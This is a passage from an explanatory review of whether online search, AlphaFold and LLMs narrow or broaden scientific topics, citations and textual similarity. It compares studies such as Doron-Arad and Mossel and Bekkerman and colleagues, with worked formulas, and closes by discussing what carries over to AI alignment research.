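Most of the extra NIH papers were not among the top 5% by citations, and the team could follow projects for only a year or two. The 5% gain is also far smaller than the gains in the preprint study. Qian and colleagues suggest that LLMs may speed up writing more than the research itself, which still needs data and experiments.

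Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that the ideas in proposals written with LLMs often replicate earlier projects. The study it covers didn't measure replication, and a proposal near the centre can contain a new idea. Investigators who used LLMs more heavily moved no further from their own earlier proposals, but they described projects closer to what the agency already funded.

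### Broader scientists in a narrower group

The topics that a group studies can narrow while each member's widen, just as its citations can. Suppose three biologists write four papers each, before and after they start using the same LLM to look for ideas:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist A | 3 on bats, 1 on moths | 2 on bats, 1 on corals, 1 on mosses |
| Scientist B | 3 on corals, 1 on sponges | 2 on corals, 1 on bats, 1 on mosses |
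| Scientist C | 3 on mosses, 1 on ferns | 2 on mosses, 1 on bats, 1 on corals |
| Entropy of each scientist's papers | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| Topics covered by the group | 6 | 3 |
| Entropy of the group's papers | 1.66 | 1.10 |

Every scientist has gone from two topics to three, but nobody studies moths, sponges or ferns any more. When all scientists write the same number of papers, the entropies obey an exact rule:

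$$E_{\text{group}} = \bar{E}_{\text{individual}} + J$$

The last term, $J$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the scientists' mixes of topics differ. It starts at 1.10, the highest possible value for three people, because they share no topics, and falls to 0.06. Individual breadth rises by 0.48, but $J$ falls by 1.04, so the group becomes narrower.

Studies of individuals measure only the first term, how widely each scientist's own work is spread. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, individual entropy rose by 0.16, so the group would have narrowed across fields only if the differences between scientists had shrunk by more than that. The team has some evidence that they didn't shrink that much. After 2022, the Gini coefficient of papers across more than 3,000 topics fell in the major fields, meaning papers were spread more evenly. Scientists who left their main field also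 moved into a wider range of other fields instead of converging on the same few.

Scientists' work may still converge as they rely on LLMs for ideas as well as prose. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas within a research area were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, and that ideas from different LLMs often covered the same parts of the area. Whole papers show little sign of this so far. Bekkerman and colleagues compared full texts using a distance based on the same divergence and found that most trends in topic diversity continued after 2022.

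## Whether papers have become more alike since 2022

Two teams compared full texts published between 2015 and 2025. In September 2026, Doron-Arad and Mossel reported that the share of scientific text closely resembling recent work had tripled. Two months later, Bekkerman and colleagues reported that papers in most disciplines were about as different from each other as before. Both findings can be right, because Doron-Arad and Mossel counted rare close matches between passages, while Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the distance between whole papers.

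### Passages that resemble recent work

Doron-Arad and Mossel searched CORE, a large collection of open-access papers, for eight subjects: astrophysics, bioinformatics, chemistry, climate change, machine learning, medicine, psychology and quantum computing. For each subject and year, they took the first 300 suitable papers, 26,400 in total. To allow for the growth of the literature, they compared each paper with a fixed pool of 3,000 papers on the same subject from the preceding five years.

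They cut the papers into overlapping passages of 160 words and calculated an embedding for each passage. Two passages match only if they meet all of these conditions:

- Their cosine similarity is at least 0.84.
- They share at least six distinctive words, which make up at least 10% of the distinctive words in the passage that has fewer of them.
- They have no run of five identical words.
- The two papers have no author in common and aren't versions of the same work.

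The rule is meant to skip copied text and find passages that express the same content in different words. The main measure is coverage, the share of a paper's words that fall inside a matched passage. Average coverage rose from 0.432% in 2015–2020 to 1.343% in 2025, with increases in all eight subjects.

In 2025, 25.2% of papers contained a match. On average, about 5% of the text in those papers was inside matched passages (1.343 / 25.2), equivalent to one passage in a 3,000-word paper. This share has changed fairly little since 2015, so the rise comes mainly from more papers having a match. Matched papers rarely cited each other. The number of matched pairs grew from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but the number of pairs with a citation between them grew only from 27 to 36.

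#### Checks on the matches

Doron-Arad and Mossel found almost no similarity between bioinformatics papers and papers on climate change, as one would expect for such different fields. They also tested the matching rule on 6,000 artificial pairs of passages. The rule found 81.1% of the true matches, and 99.6% of the matches it reported were correct. The true matches were rearranged versions of the same passage, so the rule may do worse on real papers.

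The rise remained after adjusting for paper length and publisher mix, and after excluding passages about methods. It also appeared in Europe PMC, a separate database, for the three subjects tested there. Coverage in that database rose from 1.556% to 2.972%, and fewer than 2% of the papers were also in the CORE sample. The earlier Europe PMC figure is higher than the 2025 figure from CORE, so the percentages are useful only for comparing years within one database.

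Sampling the same number of papers from each year doesn't remove every effect of the literature's growth. CORE ranks papers by how well they fit the search words. If it holds more papers on climate change from 2025 than from 2015, the top 300 for 2025 may fit the search more closely, and so resemble each other more, even if papers on the topic haven't become more alike overall. Doron-Arad and Mossel partly addressed this by comparing recent papers with earlier ones that had similar titles, and still found a rise in similarity. They acknowledge that their samples aren't random and that CORE's coverage and rankings may change over time.

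#### A rise that started before ChatGPT

Doron-Arad and Mossel estimated when the change began by comparing the yearly averages with lines that stay flat for some years and then rise steadily. The best-fitting line starts to rise in 2021, and two-fifths of its increase up to 2025 comes before the end of 2022. ChatGPT had only just appeared by then, so it can't have started the trend, though it may have continued or accelerated it. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider LLMs a plausible contributor but don't claim to have found the main cause.

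The starting year is less certain than the rise itself. The team put the eleven years in every possible order and found that only 720 of the 39,916,800 orders fitted as well as the real one. The upward pattern is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but almost any steady rise would pass the same test, whether it began in 2019 or 2022. A slow drift from 2021 followed by a faster rise after ChatGPT could also look much like a straight line.

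A study of one conference supports the early date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. In samples of 25 papers from each year, the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers stayed at 0.37–0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell to 0.39% in 2026. The 2024 papers were the first that could have been written with widely available LLMs, three years after the rise began. If LLMs were making the phrasing more uniform, one would also expect the 2026 figure to be the highest. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which may also have affected the writing.

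#### Pairs with the same idea

Doron-Arad and Mossel then asked whether the matched passages expressed the same scientific idea. One LLM summarised each passage in at most 20 words without seeing its match, and another compared the two summaries. The second LLM classified 155 pairs from 2015 to 2020 as having the same idea (about 26 a year), and 459 from 2021 to 2025 (about 92 a year).

This is weaker evidence of repeated ideas than it seems, because the LLMs checked only passages that already matched. Overall, about 6% of the matches they checked expressed the same idea. Even if that share stayed constant, the number of matches expressing the same idea would rise with the total number of matches, and matched pairs of papers became 4.5 times as common between 2015 and 2025.

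Two papers can also share an idea without reporting the same finding. Doron-Arad and Mossel illustrate their method with two invented passages that they label as the same idea. Both passages explain a standard technique that astronomers use to study a distant planet's atmosphere from the starlight that passes through it. Two papers could include these passages as background and report different discoveries.

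### The average distance between papers

Bekkerman and colleagues analysed about 2.5 million papers. Those in computer science, mathematics and physics came from arXiv, and those in the health and life sciences came from PubMed Central. The team represented each paper as a mix of scientific terms, which they identified with a list of Wikipedia titles and headings. If $p$ and $q$ are the mixes of two papers, the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is the square root of their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

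$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{E\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{E(p)+E(q)}{2}}$$

Here $E$ is Shannon entropy with base-2 logarithms, and $(p+q)/2$ is the mix from pooling the two papers equally. The distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for papers with no terms in common. If each paper uses four terms equally often and they share two of them, the pooled mix has an entropy of 2.5 and each paper has an entropy of 2, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

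The team defined topic diversity as the average distance between randomly chosen papers from the same discipline and year, using 100,000 pairs each time. Two random papers share few terms, so the average is about 0.98. The table shows how it changed, along with the length of papers:

| Discipline | Yearly change in distance, 2015–2022 | Yearly change in distance after 2022 | Words added per paper each year, 2015–2022 | Words added per paper each year after 2022 |
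|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.00186 | −0.00113 | +163 | +231 |
| Mathematics | −0.00016 | +0.00025 | +265 | +64 |
| Physics | −0.00027 | −0.00012 | +306 | −24 |
| Health sciences | −0.00018 | −0.00066 | +137 | +331 |
| Life sciences | −0.00015 | −0.00052 | +230 | +539 |

Similarity among mathematics and physics papers barely changed. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, with a total fall of 0.016 over the decade. This trend began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field's growing focus on AI as a subject, which makes papers more alike whether or not anyone used AI to write them. "Deep learning" went from the 152nd most common term in 2015 to the 31st in 2025, and "language model" went from 970th to 28th.

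#### Boilerplate and longer papers

Bekkerman and colleagues excluded 105 stock phrases, such as "creative commons" and "conflict of interest", from their figures for the health and life sciences. With the phrases left in, topic diversity seemed to fall much faster after 2022, mainly because more papers had begun to include standard statements about licences, data and contributors. But the list contains some phrases that describe the research itself, such as "statistical analysis" and "study design", so the filter may also have removed some real similarity.

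Boilerplate can also hide a rise in similarity. In an early version of their analysis, Kosch and colleagues found that shared phrasing had recently declined. The decline disappeared when they removed the publisher's copyright notice, which was in 20 of 25 papers in one sample from 2020 but only 6% of papers from 2019.

A small decline remains in the health sciences even after the filtering. Bekkerman and colleagues think it probably comes from boilerplate they missed. Their statistical test favours a faster decline after 2022 by about 7 to 1, but that evidence disappears when 2025 is excluded. When they moved the break in the trend from 2022 to 2023, the acceleration became statistically significant, which they attribute to publication delays in biomedicine. Those delays would also postpone any effect of LLMs, so the explanation doesn't rule one out.

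Longer papers may account for some of the decline in distance between papers. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, show that this kind of measure makes short texts look more different than they are, because a short text leaves out many of the rare words that a longer one might share with other texts. After 2022, papers in the health and life sciences lengthened faster and the distance between them fell faster. In mathematics and physics, growth in length slowed or stopped, and so did the decline in distance. Bekkerman and colleagues don't describe any correction for length. Length is unlikely to explain the trend in computer science, though, because life sciences papers lengthened faster before 2022 without becoming much more alike.

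### How both studies can be right

For 2025, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared 2,400 papers with 3,000 earlier papers each, a total of 7.2 million pairs. Of these, 1,310 matched, or about one in 5,500, up from one in 25,000 for 2015. Even at such a low rate, a quarter of papers can have a match, because each is compared with 3,000 others.

An average over all pairs would hardly change. Suppose the typical distance is 0.98 and every additional matched pair consists of two papers with identical terms, so their distance is 0. The average would fall by

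$$0.98 \times \frac{1{,}310 - 290}{7{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.00014$$

The yearly averages of Bekkerman and colleagues typically differ from a straight line by 0.0003 to 0.0008, so the effect of even this extreme case would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Real matches usually cover a small part of a paper, so their effect would be smaller still.

The samples also differ. Doron-Arad and Mossel compared papers on the same subject, but a random pair from the health sciences might be a paper on tooth decay and one on malaria. If a discipline has 100 subfields of equal size, only 1% of random pairs come from the same subfield. Papers within every subfield could become noticeably more alike while the average for the discipline showed only a hundredth of the change. Unlike embeddings, a mix of terms also treats synonyms as unrelated.

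#### What an average near 1 can show

An average distance near 1 can register narrowing, but the numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a share $s$ of the terms in two papers is identical and the rest have nothing in common. Their distance is then

$$d = \sqrt{1-s}$$

A distance of 0.98 corresponds to an overlap of 4%, and a distance of 0.964 to an overlap of 7%. The fall of 0.016 in computer science is therefore only a small percentage of the distance, but it could mean that the typical overlap between papers rose by more than three-quarters. Bekkerman and colleagues call the yearly shifts after 2022 "substantively imperceptible" because they amount to about 0.06% of the distance. In the health sciences, the shift had added up to about 0.0014 by 2025. By the same formula, that is a relative increase of about 7% in overlap, which is modest but not obviously negligible.

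The average is much better at detecting one topic that takes over a discipline than the loss of many small ones. If papers on the same topic are a distance $d_{\text{same}}$ apart and papers on different topics are $d_{\text{diff}}$ apart, the average is

$$\bar{d} = d_{\text{diff}} - H\,(d_{\text{diff}} - d_{\text{same}})$$

where $H$ is the Herfindahl index of the topics, which is also the chance that two random papers share a topic. With distances of 0.90 and 0.98, two kinds of narrowing would have very different effects:

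| Change in the discipline | Herfindahl index before | Herfindahl index after | Fall in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 equal topics disappear | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0002 |
| One topic grows from 10% to 40% of papers, and 90 others shrink equally | 0.019 | 0.164 | 0.012 |

The second change is similar in size to the fall in computer science. The first would not show up in this data, even though it would eliminate a fifth of the discipline's topics. The flat lines for physics and mathematics are therefore good evidence that no single subject has taken over, but we can learn little from them about whether small subjects are disappearing.

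The matching method has different limitations. It would miss a general convergence in which every paper became slightly more similar to the others but few passages crossed the 0.84 threshold. It also ignores similarity to papers more than five years old. And because it starts from a fixed list of subjects, it can't show whether scientists have abandoned other subjects.

### Abstracts in information systems journals

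The third study compares groups of authors. Safari and Babaei (2026) examined 13,847 articles from 44 journals in information systems, the study of how organisations and people use computing, in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, released in March 2026. They used embeddings of titles and abstracts to measure each article's average distance from the 10 most similar articles of the previous two years. An article scores high if even its closest predecessors are far away. The measure is therefore more sensitive to close resemblance than knowledge extent is, because knowledge extent depends on the paper farthest from the centre.

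The study compared articles whose first authors were at institutions in six English-speaking countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, with articles whose first authors were elsewhere. After 2022, the novelty of articles from the other countries fell by 0.176 standard deviations, or about 7 percentile points, relative to those from the English-speaking countries. Articles from the other countries had started 0.201 standard deviations ahead, so they lost most of their lead but didn't fall behind.

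The study can't show whether the field as a whole became less novel, because Safari and Babaei rescaled the scores so that every year has the same average. They did this to allow for the growing number of earlier articles, but it would also remove any change that affected all authors equally.

They also warn against concluding that LLMs caused the shift. Authors in both groups could use ChatGPT, and the data don't record who did. An author's institution also doesn't show their first language. The topics, authors and editorial decisions in these journals may all have changed after 2022. Among 1,079 authors who published both before and after the change, the estimate was similar (−0.142) but no longer statistically significant.

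The timing gives another reason for doubt. When Safari and Babaei counted 2023 as part of the earlier period, the estimated shift shrank to 0.137. If the shift had begun only in 2024, moving 2023 should have raised the estimate, so part of the shift had probably appeared by 2023. Many articles published that year were probably written, or at least begun, before ChatGPT existed.

Even if LLMs made these abstracts more similar to earlier ones, the research itself may be as original as before. Feng and colleagues suggest that conventional language may make a paper's contribution easier to find and understand, particularly when its authors work across languages.

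## What could explain the patterns

Few of the studies test a cause directly. The table shows what each one compared, what it found and the main reason to doubt that the tool was responsible.

| Study | Tool | Comparison | What it measured | Result | Main threat to a causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Online journals | The same journals as their online archives grew | Attention: distinct articles cited, concentration of citations | Narrower | One steady time trend for all journals, and no print-only journals |
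| McCabe and Snyder | Online archives, mainly JSTOR | The same journal volumes before and after going online | Attention: share of a volume's articles cited | Broader with JSTOR | JSTOR chose which journals to add, and when |
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods, mostly machine learning | AI papers and other papers | Topics: knowledge extent | AI papers narrower | AI papers may only describe similar methods, and may not displace other work |
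| Hill and Stein | AlphaFold | Unsolved and solved proteins, before and after the release | Topics: papers on each protein | Broader | Curators may process papers on neglected proteins first |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | LLMs | Adopters and non-adopters, before and after adoption | Attention: type, age and impact of references | More books, newer and slightly less-cited works | Authors choose when to adopt |
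| Zheng and colleagues | LLMs | Heavy and light users, before and after 2022 | Topics: fields per scientist | Broader | Heavy users already worked in more fields |
| Qian and colleagues | LLMs | Grant proposals by the same investigator | Topics: distance from earlier grants | Closer to earlier grants | Investigators may save LLMs for safer proposals |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | LLM use not recorded | Papers from 2015 to 2025 | Textual similarity: matching passages | More similar | The rise probably began before ChatGPT |
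| Bekkerman and colleagues | LLM use not recorded | Papers from 2015 to 2025 | Topics: average distance between papers | Little change in most disciplines | Other trends in the same years could hide an effect |

No single cause explains all the patterns. A search engine that ranks papers by citations and a program that predicts protein structures have little in common, and even the studies of LLMs find effects in different directions.

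### Popularity

Evans thought that links and search rankings show researchers what others have cited, leading them to cite the same papers. If so, citations should become more concentrated, and chance should partly decide which papers become highly cited. Citation data can't show the role of chance, because we can observe only one history of science. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same small market several times.

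They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it free. A random 20% saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

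In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. This was true of the Gini coefficient, and the Herfindahl index gave similar results. To measure the role of chance, the researchers calculated how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{ij} - m_{ik}|$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. The average difference between worlds was larger than the difference between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

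Random assignment makes this strong evidence that visible popularity increases inequality. Inequality was also greater in the second experiment than in the first, but that comparison is weaker because the participants differed. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference had much effect. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which the researchers inverted the popularity shown for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

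The download counts changed which songs people chose, but not how many. In the first experiment, people in the eight worlds downloaded 30% of the songs they listened to, and the independent group downloaded 29%. This is close to Evans's claim, since he also held the number of references constant. But his best-known result is a fall in the number of distinct articles cited, and in 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments, every song was downloaded at least once. Each world in the first experiment had about 17 downloads per song, enough for unpopular songs to get a few. Most papers receive far fewer citations a year, so a similar influence could leave many of them uncited, but the experiments don't show this.

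Scientists also have more reason to look beyond popularity when choosing citations than teenagers do when choosing songs. A teenager loses almost nothing by trying a popular song, but a scientist needs a paper that supports a particular statement, and a reviewer may object to a poor choice. Popularity probably matters most when dozens of papers would support the statement equally well.

#### Position in a list

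Search engines also rank papers, and the order can affect citations even if readers don't know the reason for it. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The email goes to more than 23,000 subscribers and lists about 20 papers in an effectively random order. The paper listed first received 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than one would otherwise expect.

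The citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to more than 50%. The effects on views and downloads were only slightly smaller among readers with university email addresses, so inattention by casual readers can't explain them. Feenberg and colleagues think busy readers skim the list and focus on papers in a few prominent positions. The last paper on the list also received more views and downloads, though not clearly more citations. NBER has since randomised the order separately for each email.

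Physicists see a similar daily list of new preprints on arXiv. Papers submitted just after the afternoon deadline appear at the top of the next day's list, and many authors aim for that moment. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) therefore separated these papers from others that reached first place by accident, because few authors had submitted early that day. They compared median citations several years later, and median downloads in the first weeks, with those of papers lower on the list:

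| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, accidental first place | Downloads, accidental first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +46% |

Papers that reached first place by accident are the better test, because authors who aim for first place tend to do so with their stronger papers. But astrophysics had only 147 such accidental papers.

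Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, checked whether time zones could explain the pattern. The deadline falls at night in much of Asia, so papers from there tend to land in the middle of the list, and their median citations were about 30% lower than those of papers from Europe and North America. Among European papers, those in first place by accident still had a median of 12 citations in both branches of high-energy physics, compared with 8 and 6 for papers in the middle. Asian papers in high-energy theory showed no such advantage, with a median of 8 in both positions.

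Position probably matters in literature searches too. Haque and Ginsparg cite an analysis of search logs in which the probability of a click was proportional to $r^{-1.63}$, where $r$ is the result's rank. At that rate, the second result gets 32% as many clicks as the first, and the tenth gets about 2%. But clicks don't always lead to citations. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, the free articles received more downloads but no more citations.

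One day at the top also does little to concentrate a literature. If 20 papers would otherwise receive equal citations and the first receives 27% more, the Herfindahl index rises from 0.0500 to only

$$\frac{1.27^2 + 19}{20.27^2} \approx 0.0502$$

The next list puts a different paper first, but a search engine that ranks papers by citations can put the same papers first every day, so their advantage could accumulate. None of these studies tested that combination on scientists.

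A bias toward popular papers could explain Evans's finding that citations became more concentrated. It poorly explains his finding that citations shifted to newer papers, since older papers have had more time to become popular. Evans therefore also has to assume that search tools favoured recent work. The popularity explanation doesn't fit the results for JSTOR, which increased citations to obscure and popular articles alike, or for LLM adopters, who cited slightly less popular work.

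### Plentiful data

The contrast between AlphaFold and other AI methods suggests that scientists choose topics with plentiful data, which they could do without seeing what others cite. But data availability can't fully explain why AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, because the gap remained among topics with similar amounts of data.

Benchmarks may account for some of that remaining gap. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI users gain citations because better predictions from their field's data score higher on recognised benchmarks. A field can have plenty of data but no benchmark, meaning an agreed task and score. If AI users prefer problems with benchmarks, they will cluster on those problems even when other topics have as much data. The team could test this by comparing topics with and without established benchmarks.

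A tool's effect also depends on the stage of research where it is used. Agrawal and colleagues describe AlphaFold as a strong aid to design and expect subtler benefits from tools that generate questions. An LLM that only polishes prose needs no data set on the author's subject, so the data explanation predicts that this use would change topics little. The data explanation therefore can't easily account for why LLM users' grant proposals resemble earlier grants more closely, or why heavy users publish in more fields.

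### Rewards for publishing quickly

Scientists may choose safe topics because employers and funders reward a steady supply of papers. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a web page about the AI study, similarly argues that local incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know. But these rewards existed long before AI, so they can explain a change only if AI changes how scientists choose between safe and bold projects.

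The simplest way AI could narrow science is by speeding up safe projects more than bold ones. Even an equal increase in speed can narrow it if scientists care about their subject as well as how many papers they publish. Suppose a scientist can write two papers a year on a safe topic or one on a bold topic, and finds the bold topic interesting enough to be worth 1.5 extra papers. The bold topic is then worth 2.5 papers and the safe one 2. If a tool doubles the number of papers the scientist can write on either topic, but the added interest is still worth 1.5 papers, the bold topic is worth 3.5 and the safe one 4, so the scientist switches to the safe one.

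This explanation predicts that narrowing will be strongest among people whose jobs depend on the number of papers they publish, and weaker among those with permanent posts. It would apply to any tool that saves time, including one that only helps with writing. The findings on grant proposals fit it, since proposals with heavier LLM use were more similar to earlier grants and, at the NIH, more likely to be funded. The wider range of fields among heavy LLM users fits less well, unless they are adding quick projects with new collaborators.

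None of the studies in the table compares scientists under different reward systems. Researchers could follow scientists before and after they receive tenure, or study a country that stops counting papers when it evaluates them. If AI users with secure jobs narrowed their topics as much as AI users without them, pressure to publish would be an unlikely cause.

### Selection

If selection is the cause, users should differ from non-users before they adopt the tool, and heavy LLM users did. The career advantages of AI users also shrink among scientists with similar early records.

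AI use can vary by topic as well as by researcher. Neural networks suit medical imaging better than the study of rare fossils, so medical imaging will be overrepresented among AI papers even if no scientist changes subject. The narrower range of topics in AI papers would then not be evidence that AI draws scientists away from other topics.

The shift after AlphaFold's release is harder to explain by selection, because biologists could decide whether to use the predictions but not which proteins would get them.

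### Growth without any tool

Attention could also narrow simply because fields grow. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that readers with too many new papers to assess rely on the ones they already know. Authors then cite famous papers to show where their own work belongs, and new ideas compete with each other before any can spread widely.

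In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited papers received a growing share of citations as the field grew:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The leading papers also change less in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, and the predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. The share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it was 49% in the smaller field and 13% in the larger. Longer reference lists could contribute to that difference, because authors with more room are more likely to cite both a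 new paper and the works it builds on.

Large fields are often older than small ones and may differ from them in other ways. In the paper's supplement, Chu and Evans controlled for the calendar year and for permanent differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.74, or about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so well over half of the rise probably comes from something other than size. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes.

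The comparison of the same engineers over time is more convincing. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%, and about 2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. Established scientists also changed how they cited, so the pattern doesn't come only from newcomers with different habits.

Growth could explain why citations were concentrating on top papers in Varga's data long before journals went online. But Kim and colleagues found little change in inequality since 1996 after correcting for the numbers of papers and citations, and Chu and Evans don't describe making that correction. Growth can't directly explain why AI papers cover fewer topics than equally large samples of other papers from the same years.

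AI could still narrow attention indirectly by helping scientists publish more, though the effect would probably be small at first. A disputed published estimate is that LLMs raised output by 36% among scientists on arXiv who adopted them. If a whole field's output rose by that much, the increase would be about 0.13 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. By the estimate for engineers, a tenfold increase raises the chance that a citation goes to a top 1% paper by 2.1 percentage points, so a 36% increase would raise it by only about 0.3 points ($0.13 \times 2.1$). Chu and Evans doubt that limiting the number of papers would help by itself, because scientists might give up their novel papers and keep the safe ones.

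Chu and Evans also report a finding that complicates Evans's 2008 explanation. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a new paper that eventually reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to do so. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it took less than a year. They say this is inconsistent with scholars gradually discovering new papers through other authors' references. Following references may help established papers stay at the top of a large field, but it doesn't seem to be how new papers get there.

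### Following citations and following data

The explanation from 2008, copying citations, and the one from 2026, following data, could each be true without the other:

| | Copying citations | Following data |
|---|---|---|
| What narrows | The papers that authors cite | The topics that they study |
| If search tools hid citation counts and stopped using them in rankings | Citations should spread out | Topics should stay the same |
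| If a neglected subject gained a large data set | Citations could stay just as concentrated | More scientists should study it |
| Closest evidence so far | The music market and list positions | AlphaFold |

A search company could test the 2008 explanation by randomly varying whether researchers see citation counts and whether those counts affect the ranking. It would need to assign whole groups, such as all the researchers in a small field, because each person can cite more papers while the group as a whole cites fewer different ones. The groups would work like the separate worlds in the music experiment. If copying matters, groups that see the counts should concentrate their citations more than groups that don't, and similar groups should end up favouring different papers.

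A test of the 2026 explanation would instead need a change in the supply of data. Researchers could track a field's topics before and after some of those topics gain large data sets, counting papers both by people who use AI and by people who don't. The counts would also show whether work on the other topics declined, as displacement would imply.

Hao and colleagues combine the two explanations, suggesting that attention to the same AI papers leads authors to converge on the same solutions. Their evidence for that attention is that citations are unequally distributed, which doesn't show how authors chose their problems.

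## What carries over to AI alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. Researchers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, examine how they work internally, and look for situations where they misbehave. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) defines the field more broadly, as work to ensure that AI benefits humans. Many writers use the term "AI safety" instead, which also covers people misusing a model that works as designed.

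Each finding about AI and the focus of science depends on conditions, and alignment research meets only some of them. In the table, an inference is supported if evidence from alignment research backs it, plausible if the conditions seem to hold but the effect is untested, and unsupported if a condition doesn't hold.

| Finding or explanation | Condition | Does alignment research meet it? | Inference |
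|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers cover fewer topics than other papers | Similar papers that don't involve AI | Hardly ever | Unsupported |
| Online access concentrates citations | Databases that cover most of the literature | No, much of it is on forums and company sites | Unsupported |
| Readers copy each other's choices | Visible signs of popularity | Yes, on forums | Plausible |
| Scientists move to topics with plentiful data | Some questions that are much easier to measure than others | Yes, where benchmarks exist | Plausible |
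| AI systems propose similar ideas to everyone | Researchers who let AI propose ideas | Yes, in experiments | Supported for AI agents, plausible for people |
| A few organisations redirect research by decision | Many researchers in a few organisations | Yes, in some subfields | Supported for their own teams, plausible for the field |

### A field without a comparison group

Most technical alignment research belongs to computer science, which Hao and colleagues left out of their study. Adding it would be difficult because their classifier was trained partly on papers from conferences where alignment researchers publish, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning. The classifier would probably label almost every technical alignment paper as an AI paper, even if the researchers wrote all the code and text themselves. That would leave few non-AI papers for comparison.

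Most AI users in the study applied machine learning to data. Alignment researchers can do the same, but they can also ask AI to suggest a question, design the experiment and run it. We therefore can't infer from the 4.63% gap in knowledge extent whether AI narrows alignment research.

### The range of topics in AI research

The closest direct evidence concerns AI research as a whole. For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) downloaded all 1.84 million preprints on arXiv up to August 2020. They started with about 89,000 papers in four AI and machine learning categories, then added papers from other categories that used those four categories' typical terms unusually often.

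They estimated each paper's subjects with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It produced 750 topics, of which they kept about 560. They then measured the diversity of topics in three ways:

- **Balance** is how evenly the papers are spread over topics, measured with the Herfindahl index and Shannon entropy.
- **Rao–Stirling diversity** also takes account of how far apart the topics are. It has the same form as the measure of breadth that Nee and colleagues used.
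- **Weitzman diversity** adds up the distances between topics in a kind of family tree and ignores how many papers each topic has.

Suppose a field has three topics at a distance of 1 from each other. Rao–Stirling diversity is 0.67 if each topic has a third of the papers, and 0.04 if one has 98% and the others have 1% each. Weitzman diversity is the same in both cases.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and mostly levelled off earlier. The results were generally similar with another topic model, another way of finding AI papers, or a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. Despite the paper's title, the trend is closer to a plateau than a fall. Klinger and colleagues write that diversity has stagnated and "perhaps even started to decline".

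They dropped 193 topics that appeared in more than 10% of the papers, which could have hidden some narrowing. These topics were mostly generic academic words, but the same rule would drop a technique that much of the field had adopted.

#### Companies and universities

Companies took part in AI research about ten times as often as in other research on arXiv. Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, with and without an author from a company. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies focused more on language, computer vision, online recommendations and computing hardware, while universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and law.

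The gap is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran regressions on 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, controlling for the year and the number of papers. Eight of the nine estimates for companies were negative, but only two were clearly different from zero. When they added a baseline for each organisation, the gap often grew. But these regressions can't reliably estimate the gap, because organisations rarely become or stop being companies within three years, so the baselines absorb the effect of being a company.

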